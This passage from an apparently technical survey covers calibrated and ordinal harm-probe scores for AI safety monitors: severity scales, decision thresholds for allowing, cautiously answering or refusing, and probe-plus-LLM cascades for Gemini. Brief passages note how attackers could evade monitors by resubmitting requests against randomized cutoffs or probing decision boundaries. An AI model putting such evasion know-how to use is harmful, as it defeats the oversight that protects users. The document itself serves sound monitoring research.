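The RPS gives every cutoff the same weight, so mistaking a minor harm for a harmless text adds as much to the score as mistaking a lethal harm for a serious one. A developer can weight the cutoffs differently, and the score stays strictly proper as long as all the weights are positive. Rare levels have little effect on the average score. If one text in 10,000 is lethal, a probe that always gives lethal harm a probability of 0 adds only 0.0001 to the average RPS at that cutoff. It is therefore better to report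 the score at each cutoff as well as the total.

### Recalibrating level probabilities

Level probabilities need recalibration for the same reasons as binary scores, and Saerens and colleagues' base-rate correction for several classes applies to them directly. Suppose the probe was trained on equal numbers of texts at each level, but in real traffic 98.9% of texts are harmless, 1% minor, 0.09% serious and 0.01% lethal. For the text with a logit of 1, the corrected probability is 1.7% for minor harm and about 0.0007% for lethal harm, and the expected level falls from 2.02 to 1.02.

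The ordinal counterpart of Platt scaling refits the cutoffs and one slope on held-out texts. For four levels, that means fitting three cutoffs and the slope. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) proposes a different map for cases with very few labels. It studies language models that choose from an ordered list of options, such as one to five stars for a product review. These models were nearly always confident, with an average top probability of 0.92 to 0.96, and their mistakes tended to be in one direction.

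Giving the model's output less weight can't correct a mistake of this kind. Suppose a model puts all its probability on "minor" for texts that are in fact serious, and 10% of all texts are serious. Mixing the model's output with the overall frequencies of the levels can raise the probability of "serious" to at most 10%, which is what the developer would get by ignoring the model. CORDIAL can also move probability along the scale:

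p(level) = ρ Σ_y q(y) · G(level | s·y + d) + (1 − ρ) · π(level)

Here q(y) is the model's probability for level y after temperature scaling, π is the overall frequency of each level, and G is a bell-shaped distribution centered on s·y + d. The offset d moves the output up or down the scale, the gain s stretches or compresses it, and ρ is the weight on the model's output. The other two of the five parameters are the temperature and the width of G. In the example, an offset of one level, a narrow G and a ρ of 0.95 raise the probability of "serious" to about 92%.

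Wang, Wang and Halgamuge tested CORDIAL on Amazon reviews and on the sentiment of transcribed speech, with four language models. CORDIAL had the lowest log score of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. With 20 labels on music reviews, its log score was 0.47, compared with 0.69 for temperature scaling and 1.34 without recalibration. A more flexible method, with a parameter for every pair of levels, did best only with 500 to 2,000 labels.

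This correction would be harder to make with harm labels. Every star rating is fairly common in product reviews, but 20 random requests to a chatbot would probably include no serious harm, so their labels couldn't be used to measure errors at the top of the scale. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge prove that the map never reverses the order of two outputs, so a probe that ranks the nickname above the pathogen question would still do so after the correction.

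### SafeAtlas Guard

SafeAtlas Guard, a classifier for conversations about images, applies the cumulative model to safety. It can classify an image, a user's request or a model's response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, trained it on 1.5 million examples with five levels: safe core, safe-leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed and unsafe core.

The team first fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images, to write out the level and type of harm. They then froze the model and trained a small neural network, called a head, on the hidden state of the last token. The head outputs one number and compares it with four cutoffs. The first cutoff can take any value, and each later one equals the one before plus log(1 + e^α), where α is trainable. This added amount is always positive, so the cutoffs stay in order. The loss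 is the average cross-entropy over the four cutoffs.

To make the head less overconfident, Wang and colleagues spread each label over the neighboring levels. For a text with label y, the target for level ℓ is proportional to

exp(−(ℓ − y)² / (2γ²)), with γ = 0.75

A text with label 3 gets a target of 53% for level 3, 22% for each of levels 2 and 4, and 1.5% for each of levels 1 and 5. A text with label 1 gets 69% for level 1, 29% for level 2 and 2% for level 3. No target is exactly 0 or 1, so the logits that minimize the loss are finite.

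Smoothing the labels in the same way for every text makes the head's level probabilities too moderate for clear cases. Even if every text of some kind clearly belongs at level 1, the head learns to give that level a probability of only about 69%. A developer who wanted calibrated probabilities would have to recalibrate them on unsmoothed labels. The final risk score is 100 × (expected level − 1) / 4, so the five smoothed labels give targets of about 8, 26, 50, 74 and 92, rather than 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

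On 5,000 test examples, the version with 8 billion parameters chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and was within one level 96.6% of the time. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, scored slightly lower, at 69.2% and 94.3%.

#### Binary, graded and smoothed labels

Wang and colleagues also compared several training methods. The table gives each method's average F1 score for detecting unsafe content on 11 outside tests, as a range over the three model sizes.

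| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Binary labels | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five levels, written out as text | 77.9–78.7 |
| Five levels, with a score from the probabilities of the written labels | 79.6–80.9 |
| Cumulative head, unsmoothed labels | 79.8–80.9 |
| Cumulative head, smoothed labels | 80.4–81.2 |

The largest gain, about 10 points, comes with the switch from binary to graded labels. But the binary version was trained only on the safe core and unsafe core examples, not the disputed ones. Some or all of the gain could come from training on the disputed examples, which a developer could also do with binary labels.

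The cumulative head achieved a barely higher F1 than a score computed from the written labels, which has no built-in order, and smoothing added less than a point. F1 measures yes-or-no decisions, so this comparison provides little evidence about how well each method grades severity.

Deciding whether a text was unsafe also required different cutoffs on different tests. The team used a cutoff of 20 on the 100-point scale for several tests but 65 for a moderation dataset from OpenAI, so a text with a score of 40 would count as unsafe in some tests and safe in another.

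#### Comparisons with human judgment

Five annotators compared 600 pairs of examples and chose the riskier example in each pair, or called the two equal. Wang and colleagues took the most common answer for each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference between the two examples' risk scores.

| Difference in score | Higher score judged riskier | Judged equal | Lower score judged riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
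| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

When two scores differed by less than 5 points, annotators who saw a difference agreed with the scores only 55% of the time, little better than chance. When the gap was 50 points or more, they almost always agreed. An operator could reasonably treat a 60 as riskier than a 30, but not a 62 as riskier than a 60.

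In another test, five annotators assigned levels to 600 examples. Their most common choice matched the dataset's label only 52.5% of the time, but it matched the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction 59.8% of the time. The model had apparently averaged out some of the noise in its training labels. The 71.5% figure for exact agreement is therefore based on labels that people would often change.

#### Disagreement in place of severity

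For requests and responses, the five levels record how far three other safety classifiers agreed. Qwen3Guard labels content as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 label it as "safe" or "unsafe", giving 12 possible combinations. Wang and colleagues measured how often each combination occurred with unsafe content in two datasets that already had binary labels, and grouped the combinations into five levels. The share of unsafe requests was 2.7%, 21.1%, 55.8%, 84.7% and 96.5%, from the lowest level to the highest.

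These levels are bins of probability. Text is at the top level when all three classifiers flagged it, regardless of how grave the harm would be. The request for a cruel nickname could easily be at the top, while the pathogen question might be lower because the classifiers disagree about it. SafeAtlas Guard is therefore good evidence that a cumulative head can learn ordered levels from a hidden state, but not that it can learn severity.

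The fine-tuning in the first stage also limits what the results imply for probes. The model had already learned to judge safety before the head was trained, so the head used the hidden states of a specialized guard. A probe on a deployed chatbot has to use the hidden states the chatbot produces while answering. Running a separate guard with 8 billion parameters also gives up most of the compute savings a probe offers.

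### Scales for severity

A probe needs labels that grade consequences to learn severity, but scales with similar names can measure different things. Hu and colleagues grade harm as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories, including violence and self-harm. They built this scale by merging the eight severity levels of Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service.

The example labels mostly reflect how explicit a text is. A one-sentence prompt calling the thumbscrew an early modern torture instrument was labeled safe, but an answer explaining how the device crushed fingers was labeled medium for violence. An answer with safety advice for sexual restraints was labeled high because its instructions were detailed. Neither answer seems likely to cause much harm. A probe trained on this scale would learn to detect graphic or detailed content. That is useful for moderation,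 but the probe could miss a short, plainly worded question that could lead to serious harm.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) grades consequences directly, on a 0-to-10 scale, for 3,801 pairs of images and requests designed to test safety. A 0 means no harm, 1 to 3 minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic harm. The score depends on the intent behind a request, so a disguised request gets the same score as one stated openly. Annotators who followed this rule would give the pathogen question a high score if they assumed the sender was an attacker, even though 19 of 20 senders are harmless. That score measures how severe the harm would be if the sender had bad intent, so the operator still needs a separate estimate of the probability of bad intent.

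OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the scores, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may have influenced their results. The definitions also distinguish only four bands, so the difference between a 7 and a 10 depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

The World Health Organization's scale for harm to patients has the most precise definitions of the three:

- None: no symptoms and no treatment needed.
- Mild: symptoms with minimal or short-term loss of function, needing minimal intervention at most.
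- Moderate: more than minimal treatment, a longer hospital stay, or long-term harm.
- Severe: a life-saving or other major intervention, a shorter life expectancy, or major permanent harm.
- Death: the incident probably caused the death or brought it forward in the short term.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used this scale to grade 259 bad medical recommendations that an inexperienced doctor might make. They then tested whether language models repeated them. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 59% of the mild ones, 49% of the moderate, 38% of the severe and 26% of those that could cause death. A binary "harmful" label would not have shown that the rate fell as severity rose.

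#### Agreement on severity

Two clinicians independently graded 114 of the recommendations and chose the same level for 78.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. Weighting disagreements by the square of the distance between levels raised it to 0.88, which means that most disagreements were between nearby levels. Agreement was high, but the clinicians had precise definitions, a full case record and one specific action to judge. McKenzie and colleagues' raters, who judged the broader question of how high a conversation's stakes were, agreed less closely.

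When the two clinicians disagreed, Lopez and colleagues kept the more severe level. This is cautious, but a probe trained on such labels would overestimate severity relative to a typical clinician. A developer with several ratings per text can instead use all of them. If one annotator chooses minor and another serious, the target for "worse than minor" is 0.5. Using all the ratings softens the labels only where annotators disagree, unlike the uniform smoothing in SafeAtlas Guard.

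Language models can grade far more texts than people can, but they are less reliable on answers than on requests. Hu and colleagues compared two models' labels with human labels on their four-level scale. GPT-5 matched 93.4% of the human labels on answers, but most of those labels were "safe". Its average F1 over the four levels was only 0.36 for answers, compared with 0.75 for requests. Of its 329 errors on answers, 233 were false alarms, 76 were missed harms, and 20 were confusions between two harmful levels. The main causes of error were educational content and alarming words in harmless contexts. A probe trained on such labels would learn the same mistakes, and recalibrating it on more labels from the same grader would not reveal them.

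### Ordered information in hidden states

Cumulative probes trained on hidden states have worked for quality ratings, which are ordered like levels of harm. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, to rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They trained ordinal probes on the hidden state just before each rating, using expert ratings of 1,280 summaries as labels, and tested the probes on the other 320.

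The table shows how well Gemma's own ratings and the probe's predictions matched the experts. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Criterion | Gemma's own rating | Probe on Gemma's hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |

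The probe matched the experts better than Gemma did on three of the four criteria. But the probe had an advantage, because it had learned from more than a thousand expert ratings while Gemma was given only written instructions. The fluency result may also be partly an accident, because the instructions asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test data, so a probe could do well partly by recognizing the article.

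In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict ordered labels for images: a person's age group, the severity of diabetic eye disease, the period of an old photograph and the attractiveness of a picture. When the prompt described the scale, the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the true labels ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 across three models. The probes treated the levels as separate classes, so the results don't show that one direction is enough for all the cutoffs. The paper also reports results from the layer that did best on the test data, which makes the correlations somewhat optimistic.

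The correlation for eye disease, the only one of the four labels that measures severity, rose from between 0.26 and 0.37 with a neutral prompt to about 0.76 with the prompt that described the scale. The models apparently collected the relevant information at the last token mainly when the prompt described the scale.

This matters for harm probes because a deployed chatbot answers users' questions without being asked to rate severity. The summary ratings and SafeAtlas Guard also relied on prompts that asked for a judgment, so it remains uncertain how well an ordinal probe would grade severity from activations recorded while a chatbot answers users. The harm probes of McKenzie, Kramár, Alfano, Cunningham and their colleagues use such activations, but with binary labels.

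A developer could run a first test on McKenzie and colleagues' data with little extra work by restoring the texts with middling ratings, training a cumulative probe on GPT-4o's original ratings, and checking its calibration at each cutoff. However, those ratings measure stakes, which differ from severity of harm. A conversation about emergency surgery has high stakes even if nobody intends or causes harm. A test for severity would need new labels that grade consequences, with enough examples at the top level to check the last cutoff.

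## When a graded score changes the right decision

A calibrated probability and an estimate of severity both take extra labelled data, so an operator needs to know when they would change what happens to a request. The operator can work this out by comparing the expected loss from each available action. If there are only two actions and their losses are fixed, a yes-or-no flag can lead to equally good decisions.

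### Two actions with fixed costs

Suppose an operator can either allow a request or refuse it. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful and S the severity of the harm, in the same units as the operator's other costs. Refusing costs C, mostly in lost usefulness, and prevents an amount B of the harm if the request is harmful. The expected cost is pS for allowing and C + p(S − B) for refusing, so refusing is cheaper when

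p > C / B

If refusing a request costs C = 1 and prevents B = 5 units of harm when the request is harmful, the cutoff is C / B = 0.2, so the operator should refuse some requests that are probably harmless. The general formula in Elkan's paper also lets the cost of refusing depend on whether the request is harmful. If refusing an attacker costs nothing, for example, the cutoff is C / (C + B), or about 0.17.

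The cost ratio is a cutoff for true probabilities, so applying it to polarized scores can lead to wrong decisions. But the operator can move the cutoff instead of correcting the scores. In the earlier example of ten texts, the polarized probe scores the three groups at 0.01, 0.97 and 0.99, while the true shares of harmful texts in those groups are 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Cost ratio C / B | Groups to refuse | Cutoff on recalibrated scores | Cutoff on polarized scores |
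|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | all three | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 50% and 75% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 75% only | 0.6 | 0.98 |

The two cutoffs refuse the same texts in every row. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved that a raw cutoff is sufficient whenever the true frequency of harm never falls as the raw score rises. The right cutoff is the raw score at which that frequency reaches the cost ratio. They also showed that no other rule using only the score has a lower expected cost, so recalibration can't reduce that cost further.

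Miscalibration can cause losses if the operator uses the cost ratio directly as a cutoff on raw scores. According to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the expected loss on each wrongly decided text is B times the gap between the true frequency and the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 0.2 and B = 5, the operator would allow the four texts that score 0.01, although their true frequency of harm is 0.25, and the expected loss on each would be 5 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.25.

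#### The case for a binary flag

A tuned flag is the better choice for a monitor that only blocks or allows and whose policy covers harms of similar severity. It makes the same decisions as a perfectly recalibrated score, but the developer only has to find the score above which harm is frequent enough to justify blocking, rather than fit the whole calibration curve. If the operator limits the false alarm rate instead of weighing false alarms against missed harms, a sample of harmless traffic is enough to set the cutoff. Auditors then check the cutoff and measure the rates of false alarms and missed harms.

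Elkan likewise recommends finding the cutoff empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, whose rankings tend to be correct although their probabilities are usually too extreme. The one technical requirement is that the software preserves the order of the scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI software, every score above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so putting the cutoff on the logit is safer.

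A poor ECE is therefore a weak reason to recalibrate a flag. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 cost ratios from 0.01 to 0.99. They first made decisions from the raw scores, using the cost ratio as the cutoff, then measured how much recalibration improved those decisions. ECE and three other measures of calibration error hardly predicted the improvement. An estimate based on their formula, which counts only errors that put a score on the wrong side of the cutoff, explained 88% of the variance in improvement.

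Changing the cutoff or recalibrating the scores can't separate texts that have the same score. In the earlier example, 200 texts all scored 0.7, but half had a 50% chance of being high-stakes and half had a 90% chance. With a cost ratio of 0.6, the operator should act only on the texts with a 90% chance, so the shared score leads to wrong decisions. With a cost ratio of 0.3, acting on all 200 is right, and separating them wouldn't change the decision.

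### A third action

Many systems can also give a more cautious answer, such as general information without instructions. Suppose the three actions have the losses below, where H = p × S is the expected harm if the operator does nothing.

| Action | Cost of acting | Harm prevented | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0% | H |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 + 0.4H |
| Refuse | 1 | 95% | 1 + 0.05H |

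Allowing and the cautious answer have equal losses when H = 0.3 + 0.4H, which gives H = 0.5. The cautious answer and refusal have equal losses when 0.3 + 0.4H = 1 + 0.05H, which gives H = 2. Between these values the cautious answer is best, because it prevents more harm than refusal does per unit of fixed loss. If its fixed loss were more than about 0.63 instead of 0.3, it would never be the best action.

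| Request | H | Allow | Cautious answer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, S = 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | **0.66** | 1.05 |
| p = 0.1, S = 100 | 10 | 10.00 | 4.30 | **1.50** |
| p = 0.3, S = 4 | 1.2 | 1.20 | **0.78** | 1.06 |

The first request is nine times as likely to be harmful as the second, but the operator should answer the first cautiously and refuse the second. An operator who looked only at the probability of harm would treat the first more strictly.

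Polarized scores lead the operator to the wrong decision on the third request. If the probe gives it 0.95, the operator computes an expected harm of 3.8 and refuses, which loses 0.28 more than the cautious answer would. If the probe gives it a score near 0, the operator allows it and loses 0.42. For harms of severity 4, the cautious answer is right for probabilities from 0.125 to 0.5, but a polarized probe almost never gives scores in that range, so the operator will rarely choose it.

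However, if every request had severity 4, the operator could fix this by tuning two cutoffs on the raw scores, just as one tuned cutoff is enough for two actions. The operator needs calibrated scores when severity varies, because the cutoffs then vary too.

| Severity | Cautious answer from | Refuse from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | never |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

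To set a raw cutoff for each entry, the developer has to find the raw scores that correspond to six different probabilities, which is most of the work of fitting a recalibration map.

A cumulative probe gives the probability of each harm level, so the operator can compute H directly. Suppose minor harm counts as 1, serious harm as 20 and lethal harm as 1,000. In the earlier example, the text with a logit of 1 had probabilities of 0.462, 0.251 and 0.018 for these levels, which gives H = 23.5 and leads to refusal. After the base-rate correction for realistic traffic, H is about 0.04, so the operator should allow the request.

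#### Safe-completions at OpenAI

OpenAI has trained models to use a middle action between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks from a distance, which ask for the same technical details but differ in how suspicious they sound. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the neutral version and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the neutral version, but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

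GPT-5's training included three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" with only high-level guidance, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations got a safety score of 0, and borderline ones got a score between 0 and 1. For example, a very helpful answer with a borderline violation would get a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a moderately helpful and fully safe one would get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

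The team used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare this method with refusal training in two models that were otherwise trained alike. The new method made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on other requests. It also made the remaining violations less severe and the safe answers more helpful. These results support having a middle action, but they are not evidence about harm scores, because the model itself chose how to respond.

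### Conditions that favor graded scores

#### Severity that differs between cases

In an example from Elkan, a bank decides whether to approve credit card transactions that may be fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a transaction gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 transaction if the probability is above 2%.

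The bank at least knows the amount at stake. Elkan (2001), summarizing joint work with Bianca Zadrozny in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, points out that when costs are also unknown, the operator needs to estimate both the probability and the cost. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) also separates the two, defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

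#### Costs and policies that change after training

If false alarms become twice as bad, an operator needs a new cutoff but doesn't have to retrain the probe. An operator with calibrated scores can compute the new cutoff immediately, while one who tuned a single raw cutoff has to go back to labelled data to find another.

Changing how severe a harm must be before it counts is harder, because it changes which texts are unsafe. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, measured this with 4,000 requests and responses that annotators had graded on five levels of severity. Their strict policy treats everything above the lowest level as unsafe, and their loose policy only the top two levels. They gave existing binary classifiers a new cutoff for each policy, but Qwen3Guard's F1 score on requests still fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. FlexGuard, a language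 model trained to output a severity score from 0 to 100, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3.

Both F1 scores drop partly because fewer examples are unsafe under the loose policy. Half are unsafe under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one, so flagging every example would yield an F1 of 67 under the strict policy and 40 under the loose one. But both classifiers were tested on the same examples, so this can't explain the 11-point gap between them under the loose policy.

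Ding and colleagues also trained the same base model in several ways, which shows that the advantage comes from information about severity rather than from a continuous score alone. The model's average F1 on requests was 64.3 with binary labels and 64.6 with random scores that averaged 20 for safe texts and 80 for unsafe ones. It rose to 77.9 with severity scores from another language model, adjusted to agree with the binary labels. All of these classifiers are language models, so the results don't show whether a probe would gain as much.

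#### Scores that the operator combines

Suppose two monitors, each trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, score the same text. If their errors are independent within each class, Bayes' rule lets us combine their scores by adding their logits, but only if both sets of logits have the right scale. In the table below, monitor B's logits are three times as large as they should be.

| Text | Logit from A | Correct logit for B | Correct sum | Sum with B's actual logit |
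|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each monitor ranks texts correctly on its own, but the combined score puts text 1 below text 2 when it should be above. No cutoff on the combined score can fix that order. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistakes, and adding their logits then overstates the evidence even if both are calibrated. Fitting a logistic regression to both logits on held-out data corrects the scales and reduces the double counting.

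Adding scores over a conversation causes a similar problem. If one user sends 20 requests that each have a 5% chance of being harmful, and another sends a single request with a 50% chance, the expected number of harmful requests is 1 for the first user and 0.5 for the second. If the probe's logits are twice as large as they should be, the first user's requests each score 0.003 and add up to only 0.06, while the second user's request still scores 0.5. The operator would then investigate the wrong user first. *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026) similarly criticizes existing methods for AI agents for estimating uncertainty at each step separately and ignoring how it compounds over a task.

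#### People who read the number

Anyone can use a calibrated probability, unlike a tuned cutoff, which is useful only to someone who knows how it was tuned. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. This rule works with any calibrated forecast, even one that uses little information. Someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors can use the same forecast with a different cutoff.

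*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) cites a stronger result, from Foster and Vohra (1999), that a forecast is perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts it could do better by consistently replacing an action they choose based on it with another, however they value the outcomes. A security team and a legal team with different priorities could therefore use the same harm score, as long as it is calibrated.

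### Measured gains in tool calling

The best evidence that calibrated scores from internal states improve decisions comes from AI agents that call other software, known as tools. An agent should make a call only if the probability that it is correct is above a cutoff. If a correct call earns a reward of 1, a wrong call a penalty of r, and no call 0, the cutoff is r / (1 + r), so a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence.

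*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) estimates a language model's confidence in a tool call from the model's hidden states. The method decodes each layer's hidden states into text, as if that layer were the last, and measures how similar each text is to the final tool call. A small classifier then uses these similarities to predict whether the call is correct. In tests with Llama 3 models, decisions about when to call a tool had higher expected utility with these estimates than with the baseline estimates.

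In a follow-up, *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers directly on activations. They measured utility on a scale from 0 (always making the wrong decision) to 1 (always making the right one). The table shows averages over six language models on a tool-calling dataset.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Utility, all risk levels | Utility, high risk |
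|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Classifier on late-layer activations | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The activation classifier had a higher calibration error than the recalibrated confidence but led to better decisions, because it separated correct calls from wrong ones more clearly. Recalibration had moved most scores into a narrow range. On a third task, summarizing scientific papers, both methods had a utility of 0.77.

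In both studies, the cutoffs came directly from the rewards. Tuning a separate cutoff on the model's raw confidence for each risk level might have achieved much of the gain that came from recalibration. The results support calibrated scores for operators who need to handle many risk levels, but they don't show that a calibrated score beats a flag with a tuned cutoff at a single risk level.

### Objections

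#### Costs of harm are guesses

Nobody can say precisely how much worse a leaked home address is than an insult. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* finds a similar tension in the AI Act. The Act's definition of risk implies numbers, but the Act also covers harms to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgment.

But a binary flag also depends on a guess. An operator who refuses every request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful is acting as if refusing a harmful request prevented 20 times as much harm as any refusal causes. Writing down estimates of both harms makes this assumption explicit, and the estimates can be rough. In the three-action example, the cautious answer is best for a request with p = 0.3 at any severity from 1.7 to 6.7, so an estimate of 4 could be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction without changing the decision.

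Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. An operator who counts 5 units of harm both as a cost of allowing an attack and as a benefit of refusing it has counted the harm twice, and will set the cutoff at half the right value.

The objection is strongest for extreme harms. If severity is a million, the three-action rule means refusing every request with a probability above two in a million. Nearly every question on the topic might exceed that threshold, so the guess about severity would decide the outcome almost regardless of the probe's score.

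#### Graded responses are harder to audit and explain

Having three actions and several severity levels means more cutoffs to justify and more kinds of error to measure. A user who gets a vague answer may not know that the system has held something back. The middle action can also help attackers, who can reword a request until the answers become more detailed. Ding and colleagues mention the risk of users probing their classifier's decision boundaries. They recommend limiting how often users can send requests and watching for systematic attempts.

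An operator can keep the rules manageable by using a few fixed levels, as in the table of cutoffs by severity, and recording the probability, severity level and action for each request. An auditor can then check whether the operator followed the table, and separately whether the probabilities and severity levels were accurate. A single flag makes the first check easier, but it doesn't record whether the operator refused a request because harm was likely or because it would have been severe. If the middle action has little benefit, the simpler flag may still be the better choice despite its extra errors.

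#### Rare catastrophes leave too few cases

The more severe a harm is, the lower the probabilities the operator has to estimate accurately. At severity 100, the cautious answer is best once the probability of harm reaches 0.005. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.005 for requests with a given score, reviewers would have to check about 600 of them and find none harmful. At severity 10,000, they would have to check about 60,000. Reviewers also often couldn't tell from the text whether the sender was a student or an attacker.

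A low overall calibration error doesn't show that a probe is well calibrated on requests that could lead to a catastrophe, because there are too few of them to affect the error much. A cumulative probe could extrapolate from more common harms, but this would be reliable only if the same features also predict catastrophes.

Graded scores are most useful for harms that are common enough for the scores to be checked, such as harassment, fraud and ordinary cyberattacks. For help with growing a dangerous pathogen, flagging the whole topic as a precaution is easier to defend than relying on an estimated probability of 0.00003 that nobody can verify.

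## Using probe scores to escalate, reroute and steer

When a probe gives a text a middling score, an operator can have a second classifier check it. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute, such as a probe, scores every text and sends some of them to a slower classifier that needs more compute, usually another language model. Other systems route suspicious requests to a less capable model, or change the original model's activations while it answers.

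### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 50, a miss has a loss of 5, and a second opinion has a loss of 1 and is always right. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, the expected loss is 5p for allowing it and 50(1 − p) for flagging it. Both are above 1 when p is between 0.2 and 0.98, so a second opinion has the lowest expected loss in that range. It helps most at about 0.91, where allowing and flagging have the same expected loss, so the texts that most need a second opinion can have probabilities far from 0.5.

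Polarized scores make this range hard to find. If a probe's logits are four times as large as they should be, true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.98 correspond to raw scores of 0.004 and 0.9999998. An operator who applied the cutoffs 0.2 and 0.98 to the raw scores would escalate only texts with a true probability between 0.41 and 0.73. They would treat a text with an 80% chance of being harmful as a certain attack, with an expected loss of 10 instead of 1.

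As with a single cutoff, the operator can avoid this problem by tuning both cutoffs on labelled data.

### Two cutoffs for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tuned two cutoffs on a probe's score for a cascade that detects cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. The cascade treats a request as harmless if the score is at or below the lower cutoff, and as an attack if it is at or above the upper cutoff. If the score falls between the two, a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the request.

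The comparison between systems used a weighted average of their error rates on several test sets. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

| Classifier | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 6.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% |
| Selected probe (attention averages over 10 tokens, then the maximum) | 2.64% |
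| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models it competes with. Combining it with Flash gave a lower error than either had alone, with about 8% of requests going to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. At that cost, only about 2% of requests could go to Flash if they were of average length, so this result may come from a different setting. The cascade's error is plotted but not given as a number, and the error bars overlap at most settings, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

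If the cascade sent a random 8% of requests to Flash, its error would be about 2.59%, between the probe's error and Flash's. The cascade can do better than both only if Flash corrects the probe on requests where the probe is uncertain, and the probe is right about some of the other requests that Flash would get wrong. This is why the error rises again when the cascade sends Flash more requests than the best setting does.

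To find the cutoffs, the researchers start with Flash deciding every validation case. They then transfer cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, calling the lowest-scoring ones harmless and the highest-scoring ones attacks. Each transfer saves one call to Flash and changes the weighted error by an amount they can compute from the labels. At every stage, they transfer cases from whichever end adds the least error per call saved. This gives the lowest error they can get for each number of Flash calls.

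The procedure uses only the order of the probe's logits, so recalibrating the probe would not improve the result. For some budgets, the best policy is to choose randomly between two pairs of cutoffs. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit this randomness by resubmitting a request until it gets through, though the setting with the lowest error doesn't need it.

The cutoffs depend heavily on the weights. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the selected probe flagged fewer short ordinary prompts (0.21% instead of 0.7%), but missed more short attacks (17% instead of 9%) and more attacks spread over several turns (39% instead of 26%).

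#### Attacks that never reach the second stage

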